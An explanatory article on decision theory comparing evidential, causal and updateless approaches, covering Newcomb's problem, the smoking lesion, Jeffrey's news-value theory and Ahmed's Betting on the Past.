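# Decision theory without causal or temporal primitives, and the evidential reading of Updateless Decision Theory

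## What causes and times do in a theory of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when she is unsure what will come of them. Most versions use a notion of cause, or of before and after, to separate what a choice can affect from what it cannot. A causal primitive is a notion of cause that a theory takes as given without defining it, and a temporal primitive is a notion of before and after, or of "now", that it takes as given in the same way. Some theories do without one or both. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey valued an act by how good the news of it would be. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed Updateless Decision Theory (UDT), which values an output by what follows from supposing that one's own algorithm produces it.

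### Acts, states and expected utility

The standard description of a decision begins with the acts open to the agent and the states of the world that bear on how those acts turn out. An act together with a state gives an outcome. The agent has a probability for each state, which measures how confident she is that it obtains, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding state. The standard advice is to choose an act whose expected utility is highest.

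That leaves open which probabilities to use. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has not studied and 1 if she has, while failing is worth −2 without study and −8 with it. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails, so she concludes that she should not bother. But she has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. The probabilities therefore have to vary with the act. The example doesn't settle whether the link between act and state that counts is probabilistic or causal, because the student should study either way.

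### Newcomb's problem

It does make a difference in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the following version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all of this except what she predicted.

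| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. If the agent weights each outcome by its probability given the act, she gets:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box has a much higher expected value. With these payoffs, the predictor only needs to be more than 50.05% accurate for one box to come out ahead.

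Now suppose the agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or already empty. Let p be her probability that it is full, and keep p the same for both acts:

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever p is.

### Conditioning and intervention

The two calculations suppose the act in different ways, and the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl make the difference precise. A causal graph has arrows from causes to their direct effects and gives the probabilities of each variable conditional on its direct causes. In a graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the act together determine the payoff. No arrow joins the act and the prediction.

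Conditioning on taking one box removes every possibility in which the agent takes both and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In most of the possibilities left, she had a disposition to one-box, so the predictor probably foresaw her choice and filled the opaque box. Her act is evidence about her disposition, and so about whether the box contains the money.

An intervention, which Pearl writes with a "do" operator, removes that evidence. It deletes the arrows that lead into the act, sets the act to the value under consideration, and recomputes only what lies downstream. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) states the same operation in equations. Every variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes, and an intervention replaces the act's equation with a constant. With the arrow from the disposition gone, the act gives no evidence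 about the prediction, so the probability of a full box stays at p.

The two main theories of choice differ in just this step. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act A that maximises

Σ P(S | A) · U(A & S), where P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A)

and causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that maximises

Σ P(S | do(A)) · U(A & S)

with both sums running over the states S. EDT takes one box and CDT takes both. A procedure is evidentialist if it rates an option by what is likely given that the agent chooses it, without cutting the option loose from what it is correlated with. The option may be an act, but it need not be.

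According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis gave another formulation of CDT, which builds causation into the states instead of using causal probabilities. Each state is a full hypothesis K about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does, and Lewis weighted U(K & A) by the plain probability of K. His formulation still relies on an undefined notion of cause.

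CDT therefore needs an ingredient that probabilities and utilities do not supply. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that one can estimate the numbers EDT needs by watching similar agents face the problem and recording what they chose and what they got. To estimate the numbers for CDT, one would have to assign acts to agents at random, from outside, so that the predictor could not foresee the assignment.

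The standard argument for including causation in a theory of choice uses a medical example. Suppose a gene gives people both a taste for smoking and a high risk of cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In Schwarz's version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and her probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Conditioning on each act gives an expected utility of −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so EDT seems to recommend that she give up smoking just to avoid bad news about her genes. If smoking is treated as an intervention, it does not change the probability of cancer, and smoking comes out better by 1. Defenders of EDT reply that the gene works through a craving, which the agent can feel. Once she has taken the craving into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, and EDT permits it. This reply works for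 agents who know their own desires well, but critics doubt that all agents do.

Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, found that 39.0% favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one. One-boxers point out that people like them nearly always leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky in what they were offered, since anyone facing a full box could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Schwarz adds that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever she saw.

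Sjölander measures what is at stake by imagining a policymaker who can instil a decision theory in a whole population and wants people to end up as rich as possible. On some simplifying assumptions, CDT beats EDT only if switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 here. That threshold is very easy to exceed if the predictor responds at all to how people think. But a causal theorist can accept the arithmetic and deny that it settles anything, because the policymaker chooses a way of deciding before the prediction, while the agent chooses an act after it.

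### Two places where time enters

That reply depends partly on "before" and "after". Temporal order also explains why the graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction. For Sjölander, such an effect is logically impossible because the prediction comes first. Schwarz's account of counterfactual supposition also relies on time. To work out what would happen if the agent took one box, we imagine a world that matches the actual one up to the time of the choice, departs from it just enough for her to take one box, and then follows the actual laws.

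According to Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, theories of choice disagree only about what to keep constant when comparing acts. CDT keeps constant whatever the act does not cause, which coincides with the past only if causes precede their effects. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a prophet whose accurate prophecies are caused by the later events they concern. In a graph of such a case, an arrow runs from the act back to the prophecy, so intervening on the act changes the probability of something that has already happened. A theorist who wanted to keep the past constant anyway would have to add that as a separate requirement, using a temporal primitive.

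Time also enters through learning. By the moment of choice the agent has usually observed something, and under both theories she takes it into account first. If x is everything she has observed so far, Yudkowsky and Soares write the quantity that EDT maximises as the expectation of U given x and the act, and for CDT as the expectation given x and do(act). EDT has no causal primitive, but because x covers only what she has observed so far, this form of it does have a "now" that separates what she has already conditioned on from what she has yet to see.

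### Policies and dynamic consistency

A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how evaluating acts by what an agent knows now can leave her worse off. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if the predictor expects the agent to take one box on seeing it there. Suppose the agent sees the million. Her act can no longer be evidence about the contents, because she knows them. As MacDermott and colleagues observe, EDT, like CDT, then recommends taking both boxes.

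The alternative is to evaluate a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible observations to acts. In ex ante evaluation, the agent rates each policy by its expected utility under her prior probabilities, the ones she has before she conditions on any observation. With two possible observations and two acts there are four policies. If the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent would do on seeing the million, they are worth:

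| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see a million in the box. An agent who updates on what she sees before choosing will take the $1,000, but the predictor rarely fills the box for such an agent.

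The name for what has gone wrong between the two evaluations is a failure of dynamic consistency. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, define the property for statisticians, who choose a rule for turning data into actions. A criterion is dynamically consistent if, once the data are in, the action that the best rule prescribed is still the best action. Ordinary Bayesian choice has this property, and the reason is worth spelling out. The ex ante value of a policy is a sum over observations x:

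Σ P(x) · E[U | x, policy(x)]

The act prescribed for observation x appears only in the term for x, and P(x) only weights that term. Choosing the best act separately for each observation therefore gives the best policy.

The argument requires P(x) to be the same for every policy. This holds in Lim and Park's setting because the distribution of the data depends on the state of the world and not on the rule the statistician plans to use. It fails when there is a predictor, because the probability of seeing a full box is then 0.99 under some policies and 0.01 under others. No comparison made after the agent sees the box can account for this difference.

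Dynamic inconsistency can arise even without updating. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit in advance, she would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one she makes in the moment. CDT is inconsistent in this sense in the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns nothing new before choosing. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, a CDT agent would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, because the commitment would help cause the box to be full. If she hasn't committed, she takes both boxes after the prediction. EDT favours taking one box both before and after the prediction.

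Whether this counts against CDT is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can say that it is rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand but still irrational to take only one box, because the act must be judged in the agent's actual circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory the right account of rationality if, by its own standards, an agent should replace it.

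### Removing causes and removing times

Removing causes from a theory of choice is a separate change from removing times. EDT, as usually stated, removes only causes. It conditions on the act where CDT intervenes, but it updates on the evidence first. One can also remove times and keep causes. Barnett defends a policy-based causal decision theory that retains Pearl's interventions but does not condition on observations made at certain times, and MacDermott and colleagues note that an "updateless version of CDT" would take one box even when both boxes are transparent. An updateless theory, in the sense used here, chooses by the prior probabilities without first conditioning on what one has observed, and it may or may not use causes.

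A theory can also give up both. Abram Demski, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, considers an updateless EDT, which would pick the action or policy with the highest expected utility from the prior point of view. As LessWrong describes it, UDT also gives up both, since it treats consequences as EDT does and does not update on observations.

"Prior" and "ex ante" need not refer to times. A prior can be any probability function that does not incorporate the observations, whether or not the agent ever held it. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present beliefs, though CDT also needs a causal structure. An updateless agent needs the prior as well. Demski, who favours the updateless approach, concedes in *coherent care* that this is a real drawback, because it is unclear what an actual agent's prior would be or which mathematical truths it should already include.

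## Jeffrey's theory: acts valued as news

Jeffrey set out the theory behind EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965, revised 1983). He departed from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is still the standard one in economics. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Savage sharply distinguished states of the world, which the agent does not control, from acts, which are functions from states to consequences. Savage's agent assigns probabilities to states but not to her own acts.

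Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, things that can be true or false. "The student studies", "the student passes" and "the student passes but has no fun" are all propositions, so they can be combined freely using "and", "or" and "not". According to the encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the distinction between acts, states and consequences belongs to the application of the theory, not to the theory itself.

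Every proposition has a probability, and every proposition with a probability above zero also has a desirability, written des. An averaging rule connects the two. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is given that one of them is true. Now take any partition, which is a list of propositions exactly one of which is true. The rule implies that for any act A,

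des(A) = Σ P(S | A) · des(A & S)

where the sum runs over the propositions S in the partition. This is almost the EDT formula, except that the same function appears on both sides. The desirability of A & S is itself an average over the more specific ways in which A & S could come true.

The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the agent would find the news that it is true. As Khan (2023) puts it in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, an evidentialist prefers one proposition to another if and only if she would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. She chooses an act by comparing how welcome she would find the news that she performs each available act.

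### Dividing up the possibilities

In Schwarz's example, a student deciding whether to study for an exam divides the possibilities into passing and failing. She could just as well divide them by whether her result matches her effort (she passes if she studies and fails if she doesn't). The table shows her utility for each combination and, in brackets, the combination's probability given the act.

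| State | Study | Don't study |
|---|---|---|
| She passes | 1 (0.9) | 5 (0.2) |
| She fails | −8 (0.1) | −2 (0.8) |
| | | |
| Her result fits her effort | 1 (0.9) | −2 (0.8) |
| Her result doesn't fit | −8 (0.1) | 5 (0.2) |

On either division, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

Dominance reasoning, which favours an act that does better in every state, is less stable. If the states are passing and failing, not studying dominates, as the student noticed. If they are fit and misfit, neither act dominates. Averaging with fixed state probabilities, as in Savage's theory, also gives advice that depends on the choice of states. Suppose the student thinks she is as likely to study as not. Her overall probability is then 0.55 for passing and 0.85 for a fitting result. Not studying scores higher when the states are passing and failing (1.85 against −3.05), but studying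 scores higher when they are fit and misfit (−0.35 against −0.95).

Jeffrey's figures cannot shift like this, and the proof is short. Take another partition, with members T. The averaging rule applies to A & S just as it does to A:

des(A & S) = Σ P(T | A & S) · des(A & S & T)

Substitute this into the formula for des(A), and use the fact that P(S | A) · P(T | A & S) = P(S & T | A). The result is

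des(A) = Σ Σ P(S & T | A) · des(A & S & T)

with sums over both S and T. The right-hand side treats S and T alike, so anyone who starts from T arrives at the same number.

A follower of Savage would say that the student picked the wrong states, since passing depends on whether she studies. That is correct, but in what sense should the states be independent of the acts? *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows that probabilistically independent states give EDT's answers, while causally independent states give CDT's. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that Savage's theory handles Newcomb-like cases correctly if one chooses states outside the causal influence of the acts. Savage's formula doesn't mention causes, but on this view whoever sets up the table has to know about them. Jeffrey's formula works with any table. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, counts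 it as an improvement on Savage's theory that Jeffrey's covers states whose probabilities vary with the acts.

### Neither causes nor times

Jeffrey's formalism consists of propositions, a probability function and a desirability function. David Lewis rejected the theory but described the value it maximises as "defined in entirely non-causal terms". Price (2011) quotes the passage in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*.

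Jeffrey's formula has no temporal order either. It treats propositions about yesterday and tomorrow in the same way, and an act can be evidence about earlier events as easily as about later ones. Skyrms describes problems in which the choice of an option starts out as a consequence, then becomes an act, and ends up as part of the state of the world. These are three different kinds of object in Savage's framework, but in Jeffrey's the choice is one proposition throughout, and only the probabilities change. Applying the theory does introduce a "now", because one has to decide what the agent has already conditioned on.

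### Reasons to leave causes out

Before Jeffrey, Bertrand Russell already thought that philosophers should stop using the word "cause" altogether because it had so many misleading associations. Schwarz, who cites him, adds that probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence. A is probabilistically independent of B if P(A & B) / P(B) = P(A), and the agent's own degrees of belief determine whether this holds. It is harder to determine what would happen if A were true, since that generally depends on the laws of nature and on particular facts. Causal theorists have offered several accounts of this, which may not be equivalent. Pearl's graphs partly answer Russell's complaint by making the rules for reasoning about interventions exact, but someone still has to specify the causal relations that the arrows represent.

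Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, raise a different problem, using an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett imagines finding that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. After months of this, he can find no ordinary explanation, and he concludes that it would be rational to keep saying it, so that nobody will have sent him a bill the day before. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence per "Click!". CDT seems to favour saving the tuppence, because the contents of the envelope are already fixed. EDT favours paying if the bills cost more than tuppence on average.

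CDT favours saving the money only if saying "Click!" does not cause the absence of bills. In 1954 Dummett called the link "quasi-causation", but ten years later he wrote of backwards causation, and on that usage CDT favours paying too. So a causal theorist needs to say what makes a link causal, and Price and Liu argue that she faces a dilemma. She can define causation through deliberation, so that A causes B if, roughly, doing A is a rational way to get B. In that case CDT cannot correct EDT, because she has to know whether paying is rational before she can tell whether "Click!" is a cause. Or she can define causation independently of deliberation, for example by requiring that causes come no later than their effects. She then has to explain why a rational agent should disregard a reliable link just because it fails that requirement.

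She might instead appeal to counterfactuals and say that if Dummett had kept quiet, the envelope would still have contained no bill and he would have been tuppence richer. Dummett answered that our normal ways of judging such conditionals fail when a regularity conflicts with the ordinary causal ones.

Price accepts that causation is partly a matter of deliberation. He proposes that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses, and that this constraint is a defining feature of causation. Lewis similarly took it to be a defining feature of chance that beliefs about chances constrain degrees of belief. On Price's proposal, EDT and CDT would agree in realistic cases. In the more supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, Price would take one box and say that causation is strange in those cases.

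Causal theorists can reply to the dilemma that the point of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, not to receive good news, and that this is as basic as anything in the theory of choice. If an evidentialist asks them to justify caring about causes, they can ask for a justification for caring about news. Moreover, Dummett stipulated that the missing bills had no ordinary explanation. When an agent knows of one, such as a common cause of her act and the outcome, EDT's advice is much harder to accept.

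### The smoking lesion

The main objection to valuing acts as news is the smoking case, also called the smoking lesion because some versions replace the gene with a lesion. On Schwarz's figures, smoking has a desirability of −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT seems to favour giving up a harmless pleasure.

Whether EDT favours smoking depends on the size of the correlation. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer −10, so the desirability of smoking minus that of abstaining is 1 − 10 × g, where g is the gap between P(cancer | smoke) and P(cancer | abstain). The gap is 0.6 in this example, so EDT favours abstaining, but it would favour smoking if the gap were below 0.1.

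The evidentialist reply about a craving goes back to Ellery Eells and Jeffrey, who argued that an agent who knows her own motives will not find such a gap. To see how this works, suppose that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does, and that the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving. A population of 800 with Schwarz's frequencies might look like this:

| | People | With the gene |
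|---|---|---|
| Crave and smoke | 350 | 315 |
| Crave and abstain | 50 | 45 |
| Don't crave but smoke | 50 | 5 |
| Don't crave and abstain | 350 | 35 |

Of the 400 smokers, 320 have the gene, and of the 400 abstainers, 80 have it, which gives the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. But an agent who notices a craving should compare herself with the people who have one, and 90% of them carry the gene whether they smoke or not. For her, smoking has a desirability of −8 and abstaining −9. If she has no craving, her probability of cancer is 0.1 either way, so smoking has a desirability of 0 and abstaining −1, supposing she would enjoy smoking as much. EDT now favours smoking in both cases. The agent conditions on the craving because she knows about it, and she doesn't need to identify it as a causal link.

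This is the "tickle" defence, so called because the gene supposedly gives the agent a noticeable tickle. Not every motive does that, so Eells generalised the argument to a "metatickle", a proposition T that describes all the agent's beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause C can affect a rational agent's act A only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, then, the act is independent of the common cause:

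P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so the act is no evidence about C once the agent knows T. And since C is what links the act to the state S, the act is no evidence about the state either:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

Jeffrey made a similar argument that did not rely on common causes. He said that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act gives her no new information. He also proposed that she should choose a "ratifiable" act, which Skyrms describes informally as one that is optimal if chosen. The same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so evidentialists who want to take one box cannot accept the defence in every case.

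### Where the tickle defence fails

Lewis granted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a theory of choice should also help people who are unsure how strong their own beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that we should compare theories at their best, and that CDT is demanding too, since its users have to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. This seems a fair defence of EDT as an ideal, but it is not much help to people who lack self-knowledge, such as a smoker who doesn't know why she wants a cigarette.

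Skyrms found a difficulty even for agents who do know themselves. In his model of deliberation, the agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better, and her act provides less evidence as she becomes more certain of it. Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, which Khan notes has the same structure as the smoking case. If the smoker starts undecided, with a gap of 0.6, and leans towards abstaining, the gap shrinks as her confidence grows. When it reaches 0.1, the two acts look equally good, and she stays there, nearly sure that she will abstain but never quite settled. Huttegger answers that a tie gives her no reason to stop deliberating. Her act still provides some evidence, so she has more to learn about her motives. If she continues, the gap drops below 0.1 and smoking becomes the better act.

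Huttegger accepts that deliberation doesn't always get this far, because an agent may believe that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. Suppose the gene also weakens people's resolve, so that 340 of the 350 people who crave and smoke have it, compared with 20 of the 50 who crave and abstain. An agent who knows about her craving then has a probability of cancer of about 0.97 if she smokes and 0.4 if she abstains. EDT again favours abstaining, which has a value of about −4, compared with −8.7 for smoking. Huttegger says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", since hidden influences compete with her reasons, but he agrees that she need not be irrational to believe this about herself. CDT still favours smoking, and anyone who found EDT's original advice absurd will find it absurd here too.

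One could exclude these cases by assumption. Frank Ramsey held that an agent's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to any past event. The gene was there before the choice, so on Ramsey's view choosing to smoke gives her no evidence of it. This yields the causal theorist's answer without using causation, but it makes the distinction between past and future a primitive of the theory.

Khan shows that even Huttegger's improved model fails to match CDT in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death is a reliable predictor who has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and she survives only if she is in the other city. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo reduces her utility by 1. Whichever city she leans towards, CDT starts to favour the other, and one version of CDT ends up recommending that she flee with probability 0.474. In Huttegger's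 model, the outcome depends on the sum of two initial probabilities: her probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and her probability that he is there if she flees. Provided that deliberation moves the two towards each other at the same rate, she ends up certain to stay if the sum is above 0.9 and certain to flee if it is below. If Death is equally reliable in both cities, the sum is 1, so she stays. This is a problem for the project of making EDT and CDT agree. It is less clearly a problem for EDT itself, because an agent who expects to meet Death wherever she goes may as well stay and avoid the loss from fleeing.

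### Is causal information indispensable?

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022), Vassend argues for CDT with an example that involves no predictors or common causes. A computer usually works well but occasionally freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should obviously leave it alone, and Vassend thinks she can see this without precise probabilities, from the claims that leaving the computer alone will not change the probability that it works and that tinkering will lower it.

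The trouble for EDT is that the two claims conflict if "change" and "lower" refer to conditional probabilities. The overall probability that the computer works is an average:

P(works) = P(works | leave alone) · P(leave alone) + P(works | tinker) · P(tinker)

Suppose the computer has failed about once every three weeks, so the owner gives it a 2/3 chance of getting through the next week. If leaving it alone keeps the chance at 2/3, tinkering cuts it to 1/3, and she has a 0.1 probability of tinkering, the weighted average is about 0.63, not 2/3, because an average cannot equal its highest term while a lower term has any weight. Conditioning on a craving or another background factor does not help, because the same arithmetic applies. Vassend's proof omits one exception, an owner who is certain that she will leave the computer alone, but people who are still deliberating are seldom certain of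 that.

CDT avoids the conflict by using more than one probability function. One function describes the system by itself, and each intervention produces a new function from it. Doing nothing is the operation that leaves the causal graph and its probabilities unchanged. In Vassend's model, one part of a mechanism, X, normally follows another part, U, and the mechanism works when the two are in the same state. If U is equally likely to be in either of its two states and X matches it 90% of the time, the mechanism works with probability 0.9 when left alone. Forcing X into either state cuts its connection with U and lowers the probability to 0.5, so both of Vassend's claims are true.

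An evidentialist can reply that the first claim is unnecessary. She needs only the second, that the computer is more likely to work if its owner leaves it alone than if she tinkers, and EDT can represent that. Vassend objects that the owner can then no longer set her overall probability to the observed 2/3, or have a view about the computer that is separate from her view about her own acts. But the 2/3 comes from weeks in which she left the computer alone, so it is naturally evidence about P(works | leave alone). Her overall forecast should be slightly lower if there is some chance that she, an amateur, will open the case. A neighbour making the same forecast would also take that chance into account.

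Vassend also argues that evidentialists cannot simply choose whatever conditional probabilities give the right verdict. If they could, they might set P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)), and there would be no dispute left. This is a good point, but evidentialists do require an agent's probabilities to reflect all her evidence, which in the smoking case includes the statistics on smokers. Her evidence can also include beliefs about causes. EDT excludes causes only from the rule for choosing, and Vassend himself allows that EDT is compatible with any account of what causal influence is.

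His challenge is harder to meet when the agent has no record to go by. An owner who has never tinkered with a computer still expects to do harm if she tries, because she knows roughly how a delicate machine responds to clumsy handling. In this case, an evidentialist can plausibly call her expectation a generalisation from records of other machines and other amateurs. But she has to decide which of those records apply to her, and that means judging which correlations would persist if she acted. It is not clear that anyone can do this in general without thinking about causes.

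## Ahmed's bet on the past

Causal theorists usually work out what would happen if an agent chose differently by keeping the past as it was and changing only the choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet, Betting on the Past, in which this practice seems to lead to a guaranteed loss. He presents a version of it in *Causal Decision Theory is false*.

Alice believes in determinism, the view that the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together determine everything she will do. She still thinks she is free, at least in the sense that she should be able to use a theory of choice to decide what to do. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past determined that she would take Bet 2.

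| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. But Alice can work out before she chooses that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. If she takes Bet 1, the past cannot have determined that she would take Bet 2, so P is false. If she takes Bet 2, the past did determine it, so P is true.

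EDT conditions on each bet and values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1. CDT uses the same probability p of P for both:

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

It recommends Bet 1, whatever p is. Ahmed takes this to refute CDT.

### Keeping the past fixed

The argument depends on the exact content of P. In Ahmed's careful version, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that Alice lowers her hand, which is how she accepts Bet 2. "The laws of the actual world" refers to the same laws even when we consider a possibility in which they fail. So whether P is true in a possibility depends only on the state of the world on that day in that possibility.

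David Lewis held that if Alice had taken the other bet, the earlier past would have been the same, but a "small miracle" (a minor breach of the actual laws) would have occurred shortly before her choice. On this account, P has the same truth value whichever bet she takes. CDT therefore gives weight to a $10 win that Alice is certain will not happen.

Ahmed also describes the bets as bets on the laws of nature. In the possibilities that CDT considers, Bet 1 wins exactly when the actual laws fail, and Bet 2 loses in exactly those cases. Taking Bet 1 amounts to staking $1 at ten to one that the laws will fail in the next few minutes, though Alice is certain that they won't.

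The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but Ahmed argues that it should still worry people who take both boxes, because it requires no fantastic predictor, only a belief in determinism, which many sensible people hold. He reports that everyone he tried it on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causal theorists, who denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. An informal poll is weak evidence, but the two-boxer's usual excuse also seems weaker here. Someone who loses $1 on Bet 1 can say that P was false and that Bet 2 would have cost her $10, but she could have taken Bet 2 when P was false only if the laws had failed.

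### Choosing among complete histories

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed argues that Alice should see herself as choosing between roads that were always separate, because under deterministic laws no two lawful histories can share a past and then diverge. He thinks it is misleading to picture a decision as a fork, with one road leading up to it and a choice that affects only what comes after. On one of Alice's roads P was true all along and she takes Bet 2, and on the other P was false all along and she takes Bet 1. Such differences in the past are usually microscopic and matter to nobody, but Alice's payoff depends on this one.

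On this picture she doesn't change the past, since each history has only one past. EDT already fits this picture, because conditioning on Bet 1 leaves only the histories that contain Bet 1, each with its own past.

*Causal Decision Theory is false* compares CDT's mistake to a bad bet on tennis. An oracle says that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but Nadal will win all of those on clay. Backing Federer in their next match on clay would be foolish. Similarly, CDT ranks Alice's bets by how they do across a range of merely possible worlds, although she already knows how each would do in the actual one.

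Gallow, a causal theorist, warns against this sort of reasoning in *Decision and foreknowledge*. He imagines two boxes that each contain $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take the left one and $10 if the predictor expected her to take the right. EDT recommends taking the left box, even at a price of up to $90. Gallow calls this an illusion of control, because the agent controls how much money she should expect to find but not how much is there. Like Schwarz, he appeals to a friend who can see inside the boxes and would think it a waste to pay for the left one.

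The test is less clear for Alice. A friend who knows the laws and knows that P is true also knows that she will take Bet 2 and win $1. To think that Bet 1 would have paid $10, he has to imagine that the laws fail. P and the laws together make it physically impossible for her to take Bet 1, whereas the money in a box leaves both choices physically possible.

A causal theorist could instead say that Alice's choice causes the past to have been as it was. Some theories of causation, like the one in the first half of Price's dilemma, might allow this. Ahmed objects that, under determinism, everything we do would then influence the distant past, and he doubts that such a theory would still be about causation.

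### Leaving out what the laws forbid

The simplest reply is that two of the table's four outcomes cannot happen, and without them Bet 2 is better. Ahmed answers that CDT as it stands has to count them. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) therefore amends the theory. For each act, the agent ignores any state in which the act would certainly break a law. She rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to sum to one and then calculates as CDT does. This leaves only the state where P is false for Bet 1 and only the state where P is true for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem neither act would break a law, so she still takes both boxes.

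Sandgren and Williamson say that this is not EDT in disguise, because the agent excludes outcomes based on what the laws permit, not on what her act is evidence for. They are less sure how confident she has to be that an outcome would break a law. If she must be certain, lowering her confidence from 100% to 99% moves her from Bet 2 to Bet 1, even though she would still almost certainly lose that bet. They also consider requiring high confidence or knowledge, and leave the matter open.

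Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* offers a counterexample. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of landing heads, and Alice does not know how it landed. She chooses between two bets. As before, P is the proposition that the past determines that she takes the second bet. The first bet pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and the second pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she takes the first, P is false and she needs heads, so her chance of winning is 40%. If she takes the second, P is true and she needs tails, so her chance is 60%. But the laws allow each bet to win and each to lose, so the amended theory excludes nothing and, like CDT, favours the first bet.

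One could repair the theory by using finer states that specify both P and the coin. But refining the states in Newcomb's problem the same way, so that they also specify whether the predictor is right, would exclude impossible combinations there too and lead to taking one box. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon also doubts that the theory can recommend two boxes in every Newcomb problem.

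Another causal theorist, James Joyce, denies that Alice has a decision to make. He argues that if each state of the world allows only one act, she is finding out what she will do. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case that has three possible states. One determines that the agent takes the second option and gains $100. The other two determine that she takes the first option, which loses her $100 in one state and gains her $200 in the other. Barbara is nearly certain that she is in the state with the $100 loss, and Ian that he is in the state with the $200 gain. It seems obvious that Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, but on Joyce's view there is no advice to give either of them.

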